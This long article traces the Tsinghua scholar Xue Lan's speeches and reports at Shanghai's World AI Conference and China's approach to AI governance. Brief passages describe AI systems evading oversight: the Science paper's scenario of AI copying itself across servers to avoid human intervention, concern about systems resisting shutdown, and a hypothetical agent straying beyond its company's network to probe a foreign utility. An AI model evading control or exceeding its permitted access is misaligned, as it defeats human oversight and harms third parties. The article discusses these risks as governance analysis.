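# Xue Lan at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai

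## Xue Lan, the Shanghai conference and his appearances before 2024

Xue Lan (薛澜) is a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He chairs the expert committee that advises China's science ministry on how to govern artificial intelligence. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) has been held annually in Shanghai since 2018. Companies show products there, and officials, executives and researchers discuss where the technology is going and what rules it needs. Xue has given speeches at the conference, presented reports from his institute and chaired panels. The public record of these appearances is fairly good from 2024 onwards but sparse before that.

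### Posts and principles

Xue came to AI from public policy rather than computer science. He earned a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, taught at George Washington University and joined Tsinghua in 1996, according to his official Schwarzman College biography, *薛 澜*. From 2000 to 2018 he served first as associate dean and eventually as dean of Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management. His research covers innovation policy, crisis management and global governance, and his background in crisis management shows in how he talks about AI.

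Xue is now dean of both Schwarzman College, Tsinghua's international master's college, and the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which Tsinghua approved in April 2020. Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026), a biography from July 2026, lists both posts. He was dean of Schwarzman College by July 2020 and may have been by October 2019. Tongji University's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and Agile Governance* (2021) gives him the title in its account of a lecture he gave that month, but the university posted it almost two years later. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *The Institute for AI International Governance of Tsinghua University (I-AIIG)* names Xue as the institute's head and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao as chair of its academic committee.

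His position closest to government is as chair of the national expert committee on AI governance. *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019) dates the committee's creation to February 2019. On 17 June that year, the committee published eight principles: harmony and friendliness to people, fairness, inclusion and sharing, respect for privacy, security and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. The principles were not directly binding because the committee can make recommendations but not laws.

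An ethics code for AI followed in 2021, and Xue explained the reasoning behind such documents in an interview, Schwarzman College's *薛澜*. He argued that small problems pile up when everyone ignores them, until the whole of society turns against a technology and its development stops. He compared innovation and governance to two wheels that move AI forward together. This view treats rules as something an industry needs to keep growing, rather than as a burden it bears for public safety.

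### From trade show to diplomatic meeting

President Xi Jinping sent a congratulatory letter to the first WAIC in 2018, so the event had political backing from the start, but it was mostly commercial. The organisers reported 324 exhibiting companies, 155 project signings and 108 forums in July 2021 (World Artificial Intelligence Conference, 2021). Two years later, Li (2023) reported a record of more than 400 exhibitors in *CBN Friday Special丨WAIC 2023 gets underway in Shanghai, spotlighting homegrown AIGC*.

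Governance was on the conference programme well before it became its main theme. Just before the 2019 edition, unnamed authors issued legal guidelines on AI security, which covered software bugs, hackers, algorithmic bias and structural unemployment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later translated them. In 2020 a committee of experts advising Shanghai's AI pilot zone proposed a nine-point plan for carrying out the national principles that Xue's committee had written a year earlier. The plan, the first of its kind in China according to Xinmin Weekly (2020), called for technical standards, industry self-discipline, and systems for evaluating and supervising AI.

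The conference rose in rank in July 2024, when it took on a second title, the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. China Daily's *AI must be harnessed to serve the greater good* (2024) reports that nine ministries and agencies hosted it with the city. Premier Li Qiang opened it before about 1,000 people, and the conference issued a Shanghai Declaration, according to *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Shi (2024), a reporter for the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily, wrote in *双轮并行，“发展治理”成核心共识* that every earlier WAIC had included a strand on governance, but none had covered it at so high a level or so thoroughly. In 2026 Xi gave the opening address in person, according to Jiang's *解读完善全球人工智能治理体系的重要路径* (2026).

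Xue talked about data privacy in 2020 at what was then a trade show, and he later spoke at a meeting where his government was presenting its foreign policy on AI. This change in setting may explain some of the difference between his early and late remarks.

### The pace gap, the regime complex and agile governance

The most compact statement of his thinking from before the 2024 conference comes from his remarks at the China Development Forum in Beijing on 24 March 2024. A research centre under the State Council, China's cabinet, hosts the forum, an annual meeting between Chinese officials and foreign business leaders. The organisers' summary, China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会（小组讨论二）* (2024), lists five challenges and five remedies. The newsletter Geopolitechs (2024) published a longer English version of the remarks, which lists four challenges and treats geopolitics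 separately.

His first point was that AI moves faster than lawmaking, because each law has to go through rounds of argument and consultation. Face recognition is a Chinese example. Yin Qi, co-founder of Megvii, told WAIC in 2020 that when his firm brought the technology into finance five years earlier, there were no industry standards or laws to follow. The firm built and governed the technology as it went along.

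Xue then turned to information. He said regulation is usually seen as a game of cat and mouse, in which firms hide problems and officials hunt for them. With AI, however, firms do not know what worries the government most, officials do not know what risks the technology may bring, and sometimes the two share a "mutual ignorance". This is a sharper point than the familiar complaint that regulators lack expertise. Requiring disclosure would go a long way if firms simply knew more than officials, but when nobody knows, firms have little to disclose and somebody has to do the research first.

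His third challenge was that misusing AI costs little while preventing misuse costs a lot. A forged video takes little effort to make, but protecting the public against forgeries takes a great deal. Both accounts also have him putting the cost of prevention far above the harm that misuse might cause. Taken literally, that would be an argument against prevention, which he plainly did not intend, since his first remedy was more safety research. Comparing the defender's costs with the attacker's, rather than with the harm, does support his point.

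The fourth was the "regime complex", an international relations term for a set of overlapping institutions that share authority over one issue, with none in charge of the others. Xue said the United Nations may look like the biggest body but may not be able to manage companies, and the Chinese government can regulate Chinese firms but not American ones. The main events of autumn 2023, which he also listed, are an example. In October, the White House ordered developers of the most powerful systems to notify the federal government when training them. In November, 28 countries signed a declaration at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. China put forward its own Global AI Governance Initiative the same year. None of these had authority over the others, and a developer working across borders could fall under several of them or, in practice, under none.

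Xue discussed geopolitics last. China and the United States compete in technology, and he complained of American efforts to hold Chinese technology back. But he concluded that AI governance requires the two countries to cooperate.

He proposed joint research on safety, agile governance, self-regulation by firms, stronger global governance, and an end to the American policy of "small yard, high fence", meaning tight controls around a short list of sensitive technologies. He asked what would count as a small yard. For self-regulation, he pointed to civil aviation and nuclear power as models. In both industries, one operator's accident damages all the others, so firms have a reason to watch each other. It is unclear whether AI companies see their position that way, and he does not argue in either account that they do.

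Agile governance is the remedy most closely associated with Xue, though he did not coin the phrase. In *Agile Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Hua traces it to a World Economic Forum white paper of January 2018. It means regulating in small steps that officials revise quickly, so that rules can keep up with changing technology. Under the eighth of the committee's principles, as translated by DigiChina (2019), regulators should respect the "natural laws of AI development", look for risks and resolve them as innovation proceeds, and keep studying the risks of more advanced systems. In his lecture at Tongji four months later, Xue said that government should give up the one-sided pursuit of efficiency, involve many parties, learn as it goes, and use weak interventions to get strong effects.

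China's rules on generative AI are an example of this. Seven Chinese departments had brought measures into force by August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They began the title with the word "interim", indicating that the measures would change.

In a speech on 1 April 2024, Xue asked for a framework that would be "predictable, inclusive, prudent, and agile". These goals can conflict, because a company planning several years ahead wants predictable rules and may be hurt by agile ones. Weak intervention also works only where firms expect something stronger to follow if they ignore it. Xue's answer seems to be that early, light rules spare everyone a heavy-handed reaction later, which fits the two wheels. This is a reasonable bet for harms that appear gradually, but much less obviously right for sudden ones.

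### What he said in Shanghai before 2024

Only one WAIC appearance by Xue from this period is reported with a date, a setting and quoted words. On Friday 10 July 2020 he told a forum at the conference that data governance was "a major challenge", in AI and on information platforms more widely, and that rules on who owns data and who may use it still needed work. SCMP's *Data privacy concerns weigh heavily on China’s AI leadership ambitions* reported his remarks alongside a recent American decision to blacklist Chinese AI companies over the alleged treatment of Uygurs and other Muslim minorities, but it quotes him only on data rules.

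He gave an interview at the same conference to Dou (2020), published as *China’s AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee’s Head Says*. The article is dated 12 June, a month before the conference opened, so the correct month is almost certainly July. Xue thought the 2019 principles had made a good start because they had drawn public attention and more companies had written internal policies based on them. He urged those companies to collect as little user data as possible and to guard the data they already held more strictly, arguing that users would reward them for it. The evidence for success here is the chairman's assessment of his own committee's work, and companies that publish policies have not necessarily changed what they do.

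There is very little evidence of Xue's participation in the other years. Gao Qiqi, another member of the committee, described the 2020 governance forum as the second in a row, which puts the first in 2019, but no account places Xue there. No dated report shows him speaking in 2018, 2021 or 2022, even though a governance forum was among the ten most-watched sessions of 2021. His participation in 2023 is an inference. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) describes the 2026 forum as the institute's fourth in consecutive years, so the series must have begun in July 2023. CGTN's *Multiple forums on AI governance held during WAIC* (2023) confirms that several governance forums took place at the conference that month but does not name Xue. He may well have spoken at his own institute's first forum, but any remarks he made there are not on record.

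Xue's 2020 remarks are about privacy and do not mention the danger of people losing control of AI. He gave an explanation in the April 2024 speech. He recalled that in 2020 some technologists thought it too early to discuss governance at all, and that "we weren't as concerned" then about the risks of artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work. He said ChatGPT changed this by persuading many experts that such a system could come much sooner. He gave this account four years later, but it fits what he said in 2020. By the time of the speech, he had joined well-known AI researchers in writing a paper for *Science* that called global governance urgent.

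### An independent scholar or an official voice

There is a good case that Xue is close to the state. He is a counsellor to the State Council and chairs the national committee, and he speaks warmly about the leadership. In a People's Daily interview around the time of the 2026 conference, translated by the newsletter Pekingnology (2026), he credited Xi with "vision and foresight" and said that no other country guides AI as actively as China. He saw little reason to expect more from the United States and declined to comment further on it. His remedies of March 2024 are also consistent with Chinese diplomacy, which likewise objects to American technology controls and asks for broad international participation.

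The best argument for Xue's independence is what he has said about China. In the April 2024 speech he said that many of the country's 130-odd large language models were repackaged foreign open-source models with limited originality, that Chinese data was poor, and that the gap with the United States had widened. He also blamed short-sighted investors and cited worries about unstable capital-market policy as one cause, which comes close to criticising the government. He also has standing abroad. In May 2026 he joined a discussion of AI risk on Capitol Hill convened by Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026).

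His warnings about AI escaping human control, by contrast, are weak evidence of whether he is voicing his own views. "Controllable" has been an official word since the 2019 principles, and Li Qiang used it in Shanghai in 2024, so the warnings are less bold than they sound. Xue's agreement with policy is also ambiguous evidence when he helped to write the policy. When he recommends agile governance, he is repeating a government-backed document from his own committee. He is most plausibly an insider with real views who criticises industry, markets and the slowness of regulation quite freely but does not publicly contradict the central leadership. Outsiders cannot tell what he thinks on subjects where those limits apply.

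The sources need similar care. Much of what the public knows about Xue's conference appearances comes from his own institute, which has an interest in a successful event, or from state media, which tend to choose passages that suit the official message. Full transcripts are rare. The 2026 academic speech in Pekingnology is unusually reliable because Xue reviewed the translation himself. Direct quotations in the press are the next most reliable, and organisers' summaries are considerably less so. The two versions of the March 2024 talk, for example, give different numbers of challenges. Reports of a panel he moderated are the weakest evidence of his views, because a moderator asks questions to get others talking. When I-AIIG reports that "participants highlighted" a point, anyone in the room may have made it.

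## 2024: the opening-day speech and the forum on frontier AI

Xue spoke twice on Thursday 4 July 2024, the day the conference opened. In the morning he gave a short speech to the plenary session. At a forum run by his institute, he chaired the keynote session and presented a draft report on how the world should govern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The next day he gave a talk at a separate forum on AI safety. Six weeks before the conference, *Science* had published a paper that listed him as an author and proposed much stricter rules than the draft report did.

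### The plenary speech

Xue began with the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 goals and 169 targets that UN members set in 2015 for 2030. He said a UN meeting in 2023 had found progress towards them disappointing. Xinmin Evening News quotes him citing a recent analysis in which AI helps with 134 of the targets and has adverse effects on "a small part".

The first number matches the count in *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues, 2020), but the "small part" does not. The study relied on a panel of experts and on published evidence that AI could help or hinder each target. It found 134 targets that AI might help (79%) and 59 that it might hinder (35%). These counts add up to 193, but there are only 169 targets, so at least 24 must be on both lists. Someone who assumed that the lists did not overlap would subtract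 134 from 169 and get at most 35 harmed targets. That may be how 59 became a "small part", though this is a guess.

A second calculation in the study is more favourable to Xue. When Vinuesa and colleagues weighted each link by how well the evidence suited it, the shares fell to 71% helped and 23% hindered. However, they warned that AI research tends to use quantitative methods that may favour positive findings. Many of the encouraging studies also took place in laboratories or used prototypes, so the 134 targets are ones where AI could help, which is a weaker finding than that it does. The study is also poor evidence about whether frontier models help or hinder, because it dates from January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT, and counted weather forecasting and face recognition as AI.

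The larger number would have helped Xue's argument. Several of the harms in the study fall on poor people and poor countries. For example, jobs come to require more qualifications, and small farmers cannot afford the AI-enhanced machinery that large producers buy. Xue went on to talk about gaps of this kind. *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage at 2024 WAIC* (Gong, 2024) reports that he named divides between countries in infrastructure, public literacy and governance, and said that countries must close them together.

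Xue told the plenary that China had built a fairly complete, multi-layered system of AI rules. He described laws and regulations to guide the use of AI in industry, separate frameworks for algorithms, computing power and data, and further rules for particular uses. The draft report he presented the same day gives examples. Rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media require companies to file their algorithms with the authorities. Standards for generative AI call for a bank of at least 4,000 test questions and a pass rate of at least 95%. Self-driving cars have rules for road tests, and medical AI has guidelines for registration. Providers had completed 117 model filings by April 2024.

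The system is dense, and it was in force while many other governments were still writing their rules. But most of it governs data, content and services offered to users. Few of the rules the draft lists would cover a model that was already dangerous before its release.

Xue then called for more dialogue between governments and a larger role for scientists in building international institutions. He also welcomed a resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, which China had proposed and the UN General Assembly had adopted three days earlier. China Daily's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024) also reports him calling for joint prevention and control and warning that AI "may pose threats to society over the long term". The article does not identify where he made these remarks, but they fit the plenary speech closely. Wenhui Daily reported that he wanted joint action because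 a risk that AI brings to one country is in effect a risk to all. This reasoning is convincing for a model that criminals can copy across borders, but less so for lost jobs or biased lending, which a government can largely deal with at home.

*Closure ceremony of WAIC 2024* (Barchart, 2024), the organisers' closing press release, reports Xue's most political remark of the week, that AI governance should become an international public good "rather than a small, exclusive club". Again, the event at which he said this is not given.

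### The Shanghai Declaration

The conference's official declaration made similar points. Chen Jining, Shanghai's Communist Party secretary, announced it at the opening ceremony. The English version, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), puts development first and safety second, followed by governance, public participation and social well-being. It backs the UN as the "main channel" for governance, calls for a stronger voice for developing countries and opposes technical barriers. On safety, it encourages countries to set up risk-based testing and review the ethics of research. It also promises joint work to prevent terrorists and organised criminals from using AI.

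Parts of the declaration are very close to Xue's own programme, especially a line encouraging "more timely and agile self-discipline norms for the industry". This is weak evidence of his influence, because the declaration clearly builds on official policy. *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (Cai, 2024) describes it as an extension of China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023.

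The text has no named signatories and no deadlines. It includes calls for "controllability" and for human decision-making and supervision, but does not mention the risk of people losing control of an AI system. The diplomats may have gone a little further in private. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, ministers and officials from more than 30 countries discussed "bottom lines" for AI safety at a round table during the conference.

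### The institute's forum and the authors of its report

The forum on frontier AI took place at the Shanghai World Expo Center. I-AIIG's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024) records that Xue chaired the keynotes and that Zhang Linghan, a law professor and member of the UN's advisory body on AI, chaired the panel. Several speakers went further than Xue. Andrew Yao talked about existential threats and designing AI that engineers could prove safe. Duncan Cass-Beggs, who runs a programme on global AI risks at a Canadian think tank, wanted the UN to introduce binding agreements. Gao Qiqi named unemployment, disorder and loss of control as the three major risks.

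SHINE's *Forum highlights challenges and solutions for global AI governance* (2024) quotes Xue repeating his March points about the speed of AI and the lack of a single authority. His main contribution was the report *Global AI Governance and China's Approach* (全球人工智能治理与中国方案), which I-AIIG and the technology company Alibaba issued as a draft for comment. According to Shi, Xue said that he and his team had compiled their research in it.

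The draft lists two authors from Alibaba and two from I-AIIG, with two more people from the institute as reviewers. Xue is not among the six. He presented the report as his team's work, so it is fair to hold him to its general position, but not to its exact wording. The first listed author, Gu Dengchen of Alibaba, also sat on the forum's panel.

Alibaba helped write the report and had a stake in its subject, since it develops the Qwen family of models and rents out computing power. The draft praises both and argues that markets should solve shortages of computing power and data in the long run. The report also advises officials to be patient about regulation, which Alibaba is subject to, though the company's stake does not make that advice wrong.

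### What the draft sees as the problem

The written draft sorts the difficulties of governing frontier AI into technical and international ones. Shi's report of the forum lists the technical difficulties as malfunction and loss of control, whereas the draft lists loss of control and misuse. The two accounts are closer than these labels suggest, because the draft traces loss of control to technical defects in how people develop, design, deploy or use a system. Its examples are self-driving cars and robots that run on large models nobody fully understands. Once such a model acts on the physical world, the results may be hard to foresee or trace and could be catastrophic. Misuse covers military AI and use by terrorists or extremists.

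This idea of losing control is narrower than the one common among AI safety researchers. A defective robot can do terrible damage, but these researchers also worry about a system that works well, pursues a goal its makers did not intend, and might try to stop people from switching it off.

On the international side, the draft says that institutions change more slowly than the technology for two reasons. Countries differ in industry, talent and administration, so their priorities sometimes clash. They also suspect that AI could make one country the outright winner of a technological revolution. Many governments therefore look for rules that other countries will accept but that favour their own companies, which deepens the disagreements. This account of motives is franker than the declaration's language of shared benefit.

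The gap between rich and poor countries comes next. Investment flows to economies that have already automated, and AI erodes the cheap-labour advantage that developing countries have relied on. Their weak industries then leave them with little say over the rules.

The last difficulty is that governance involves too many parts and too little agreement. Shi's account uses Xue's term "regime complex" here. According to the draft, governments describe AI risk in nearly the same words because the technology is young and nobody has yet defined the main risks. If that is right, a declaration that everyone can support is only a modest achievement, and the real disputes will start when someone writes definitions and tests.

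### Three steps and four coordinations

Shi describes the draft's proposal as having three parts, which Xue presented in order. None of them has a date, so they are closer to principles than to a timetable.

The first is to build on ideas that countries already share while accepting their differences. Here the draft calls for equal participation, responsible use and patience with the technology. The second is to keep existing institutions and add to them. The draft proposes an open forum under the UN and a scientific panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. It also calls for regulators to learn from companies' experience. The UN forum would be the "foundation and precondition" for bilateral talks. This seems a mistake if meant literally, because the United States and China had already opened official talks on AI, and making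 them wait for a worldwide consensus would delay the two countries with the most advanced industries.

The third part is to build a full framework gradually, and this is where the four "coordinations" (统筹) come in:

- development with safety;
- ethics, law, standards and testing with one another;
- domestic with international governance, including a "single window" through which foreign partners can deal with a country;
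- existing experience and resources with new solutions to the problems AI actually causes.

The second of these is the most practical. An ethical principle such as human control does little until a law requires it, a standard defines it for a given product and a test shows whether the product complies. The draft also proposes that countries discuss recognising one another's test results, so that developers do not have to repeat the same evaluation in every market. It states that no generally accepted standards or tests exist yet, and it does not specify who should write them.

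The first part of the draft warns against regulating too early. It argues that officials and the public tend to expect too much of a technology in the short run. The hype produces a bubble, and regulators then treat possible risks as if they had already arrived. The resulting rules come too soon and discourage investment. The draft also concedes that China trails the United States in talent, algorithms, base models, training data and computing power, and a country trying to catch up has more to lose from rules that slow everyone down. The conclusion says that failing to develop is the greatest risk.

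### The paper in Science

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which Xue had co-signed, has quite different priorities. It describes systems that might win people's trust, acquire money and copy themselves across servers to avoid human intervention. It says that AI might outperform people in many critical fields within that decade or the next, and that an unchecked advance could end in human extinction. *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024, with Xue, Yao and Gao among its 25 authors.

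The paper recommends that large companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It also recommends that companies publish "if-then" commitments, which set out what they will do if a model shows a particular dangerous ability.

The recommendations for governments are to protect whistleblowers, keep a register of frontier systems, monitor the use of supercomputers and set up expert agencies that can act fast. Outside auditors should have access to a model's inner workings from the start of development. Developers would have to make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. For exceptionally capable systems, governments should be ready to license development or halt it.

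The paper ties this to a mechanism meant to work whether progress is fast or slow. Strict requirements would take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones, and would relax if progress slowed. Small, predictable models and low-risk research would not face heavy paperwork.

### Whether the two positions fit together

The automatic trigger is the strongest argument that the two can be reconciled. The draft objects to rules that treat a possible danger as a present one. A rule that applies only when a model can, say, break into well-defended computer systems avoids that objection, and it places little burden on a company whose model cannot. The draft cites the paper as its third reference and accepts that experts' red lines for AI deserve scientific work.

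But a trigger works only if somebody can measure whether a model has reached the milestone, and a government that waited for the risks to become clear would have no way to do that. Bengio and colleagues therefore want registers, auditors and expert agencies in place early, and they warn that current tests can miss dangerous abilities.

The two documents also disagree about where to be strict. The draft says regulators already have fairly mature tools for older kinds of AI and should stay flexible about the newest kind, because society understands it least. The paper says the newest and most powerful systems need the closest scrutiny, for much the same reason. Both start from the premise that developers know their systems best, but the draft concludes that regulators should learn from industry practice, while the paper concludes that developers should carry the burden of proof.

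The disagreement comes from different judgements about which mistake would be worse. The paper treats being unprepared as far more harmful than preparing too soon, while the draft gives more weight to the risk of lost development. No compromise in the wording would remove that difference, but a government could act on part of both views by building up its expertise now and holding back most of the restrictions.

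The paper had 25 authors, and signing it did not commit each of them to every line. Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua computer scientist who also signed, proposed on 5 July that 10% of AI research and development effort should go to safety, well below the third proposed in the paper. He was speaking at a forum held at the conference by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation working on AI safety. Xue's talk at the same forum is the best guide to his own position.

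In Concordia AI's summary (2024), his remedies are largely the same as in March: more investment in safety research, agile governance, self-regulation by industry, and more cooperation between technical experts. The investment in research is in the spirit of the *Science* paper, while agile governance and self-regulation are closer to the draft. The summary does not include licensing, compulsory audits or the power to halt development. He seems to have shared the concern in the *Science* paper about the danger without pressing for its stricter remedies in Shanghai, at least in public. Research spending is also the easiest preparation for a sceptic of early regulation to accept, because it restrains nobody.

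Xue and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, afterwards discussed the official talks between the United States and China. Both acknowledged that the two governments may have expected different things from the talks. Xue said China was open to working with every country on AI safety, wanted a place in global discussions and would include others in the initiatives it led. Both men also saw value in meetings of experts outside official channels, which can take place before governments agree on an agenda.

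## 2025: a report on moving from consensus to action and a dialogue on China and the United States

In 2025 Xue brought one of these unofficial channels into public view. On the afternoon of 27 July, the second day of the conference, his institute held a forum at Alibaba's site on the Xuhui riverside. He presented a new report, *From Consensus to Action: Building an Inclusive and Equitable Global AI Governance Framework*, and then chaired a conversation between Craig Mundie, formerly Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer, and Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Forum on “Global Development and Governance of Artificial Intelligence”* (2025) reports that over 500 people attended and nearly half a million watched online.

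### The diagnosis and the four priorities

In its two-paragraph account of the report, the institute says governments have recently moved from theory to practical action, but that consensus is still fragile, enforcement weak and execution uneven. These problems are connected. The broad agreement that the 2024 draft described may not survive the first rule that costs somebody money, and if nobody can enforce that rule, each country will apply only the parts that suit it.

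Four months later, Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Stride Toward the Measurable AI Governance* (2025) set out this argument more fully. By then the UN had created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it, but both were largely advisory and depended on voluntary cooperation. The international AI summits had produced mainly pledges, and the Paris summit of February 2025 had weakened the safety agenda of the earlier ones. The November report warns that a flood of non-binding statements creates "an illusion of action". As an institutional document, it is better evidence of the institute's thinking than of Xue's.

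The July report has four priorities:

- building human-centred values into AI;
- agile governance, Xue's usual remedy;
- "security zones" for cooperation among major countries;
- more inclusive international networks.

None of these deals directly with weak enforcement. Agile governance relies on light intervention, and values and networks cannot force anyone to comply. The November report comes closer by recommending that companies make their voluntary safety frameworks auditable and verifiable by outsiders.

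Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, spoke to the forum by video about a new memorandum between his university and Xue's institute, meant to lay the foundation for a United Nations AI centre. He also announced a youth competition with a track on AI for less developed countries.

The last two priorities are in tension. A zone for major countries is a kind of club, and a year earlier Xue had said that AI governance should not become a small, exclusive one. He could reply that only a few countries build the most dangerous systems, so those countries have to talk first. That is reasonable, but the countries left out would still bear some of the damage. At the forum's round table, Nicole Wong, an adviser to Malaysia's deputy prime minister, called the lack of inclusiveness a key gap in AI governance. Her examples of cross-border risks included attacks on critical infrastructure,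 which a security zone would presumably cover.

### What a security zone might be

The institute's account does not define "security zones" or give the Chinese term, which matters because the Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security". For example, CAICT, a state-affiliated think tank, published the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) in both languages, and the Chinese title uses the single word 安全 for "Security and Safety". The framework is a set of voluntary promises by Chinese companies.

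Xue's phrase could therefore just as well be "safety zones". If the original was 安全区, which is only a guess, it would ordinarily mean a safe area. The zones might then be topics within AI safety on which rivals work together, or spaces where cooperation is safe from the rivalry, though a working zone would need to be both.

The November report comes closest to a definition when it recommends that countries find "anchors" for cooperation while they compete. It names AI safety, basic science and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) as three such fields. Countries would hold regular talks on these and separate "controllable competition from essential collaboration". The report does not connect the anchors with the zones, but both ideas came from the same institute within four months and have the same purpose.

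Xiao Qian, a vice dean of the institute who hosted a book launch at the forum, has been more specific about the dangers. According to Concordia AI, she argued in May 2026 that the most pressing AI risks cross borders. She cited the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to non-state groups, and the chance that one country mistakes another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. The American policy analyst Castro (2025) lists similar risks in *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI*, including automated cyberattacks and models that help people design biological threats. The two countries would probably not find it hard to agree on what belongs in a zone.

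### An accident that looks like an attack

Xiao's second danger makes a good test. Suppose a Chinese company uses an AI agent to look for weaknesses in the company's own network. The agent follows a connection out of that network to an American electricity supplier and starts probing the supplier's computers. The supplier's staff see an intrusion from China but cannot tell whether anyone ordered it.

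With a security zone in place, the two governments would already have named contact points and agreed on what a warning must contain. The company would alert the Chinese contact, who would tell the American one when the activity began, which addresses it came from and how to block it. The Americans could compare this with their own records. The company would then shut the agent down at a stated time, when the probing should stop. Afterwards, engineers from both countries could discuss what went wrong and share a test for the same fault in other agents. Nobody would have to hand over the model, its training methods or an inventory of chips.

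The obvious weakness is that a government that had ordered the intrusion could send the same warning. Stopping the agent on time proves that the company controls it, but the intrusion could still have been deliberate. Even so, the arrangement would delay any retaliation, and a government that repeatedly reported "accidents" would soon lose its credibility.

Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) lists Xue's institute, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups among the hosts of a workshop in Shanghai that week on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. The workshop's rules did not allow participants to attribute remarks, so anything Xue may have contributed is not public.

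### Whether rivals could keep the zone separate

Castro argues that China and the United States do not need shared laws to cooperate on technical safety. They could report incidents to each other, do joint research and test models for dangerous behaviour, much as Washington and Moscow worked together on nuclear safety during the Cold War.

The comparison works well for accident warnings but less well for research. Alignment research often makes a model more useful to customers and soldiers as well as safer, whereas a better lock on a warhead does not make the warhead more powerful. Testing has a similar problem, because a country that shares its results on whether a model can help design a pathogen also reveals how capable the model is. Safety would be hardest to separate from capability in basic science, the third of the institute's anchors, because discoveries can go straight into the next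 model.

Chips would cause trouble as soon as a zone included limits on training, because each country would want to check how much computing power the other was using, and computing power is the subject of America's export controls. Four days before Xue's forum, the White House had published an AI plan that called for stronger enforcement of those controls. In *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all* (2025), Liang Zheng, another vice dean of Xue's institute and the forum's moderator, objected to the plan's aim of countering particular countries' influence in international bodies.

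The institute recognises this problem in its November report, where one of the four "structural contradictions" is that competition between nations suppresses cooperation on governance. According to the report, countries that see AI as a strategic asset seek favourable rules abroad, as in the 2024 draft, and also loosen their rules at home. If this is right, a zone cannot simply be kept separate from the competition, because the same governments would be taking part in both.

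Since then, there have been signs of both rivalry and cooperation. DigiChina's *Forum* describes "tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures aimed at frontier models" before the July 2026 conference, so the rivalry had extended to a subject that any security zone would have to cover. But Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the previous one took place in May 2024, so the two governments were not holding official talks on AI when Xue proposed the zones. They could probably keep a warning system separate from their competition, and perhaps an exchange of accident reports, but joint work on the models themselves looks much less likely.

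### Mundie and Cui

Mundie spoke mostly about where AI was going. He thought people were in the early stages of moving from simple uses of AI to living and evolving alongside it, and that AI might change from a tool under human control into an intelligent partner. He wanted stable frameworks for cooperation between China and the United States to reduce misunderstandings. He also recalled that informal talks on AI between the two countries began shortly after Henry Kissinger first met Chinese leaders. He presumably meant meetings about AI late in Kissinger's life, since Kissinger first went to Beijing in 1971.

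Cui focused more on diplomacy. He said that rapid progress in AI was raising unprecedented ethical, social and political difficulties, and that countries should communicate responsibly and coordinate their responses. He acknowledged that China and the United States have different systems and interests, but asked both to avoid "a zero-sum mindset" and build a fair system of governance together. The two men agreed that healthy competition could exist alongside shared governance.

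Mundie's idea of AI as a partner is in some tension with official Chinese policy. Premier Li Qiang had told the conference the day before that people should always control AI, and they might not control a partner that evolves alongside them. The institute's account includes none of Xue's questions, so it is unclear whether he asked about this.

Mundie, Cui and Xue had all taken part in the same unofficial, or "track two", talks five months earlier. Tencent News' *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2025) reports that the talks were held by video on 28 February and covered current risks in AI governance. Mundie led the American side with Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, while Cui and Xue were in the Chinese delegation. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, which Cui advises, led that delegation. Its vice president, Zou Xiaoli,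 gave one of the opening speeches at Xue's forum and offered to organise more such talks.

Xue, or whoever drew up the programme, chose people who already knew each other and believed in dialogue. Such people can be useful because they may know what each government could accept. But nobody on the stage defended export controls or argued that America had to win, and agreement between these two guests is little evidence that their governments could agree.

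### The safety plenary and the Shanghai Consensus

The day before the forum, the conference held its first plenary session devoted explicitly to AI safety, hosted by the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). CnAISDA is a coalition of Chinese institutions that debuted at the Paris summit in February and presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its Chinese name puts development before safety and includes the term "research network". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts Xue among the influential policy figures whom the arrangement elevates, along with Andrew Yao and former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. Huo Fupeng, a government official, told the plenary that the founding institutions had acted with state support, which no official had publicly confirmed before.

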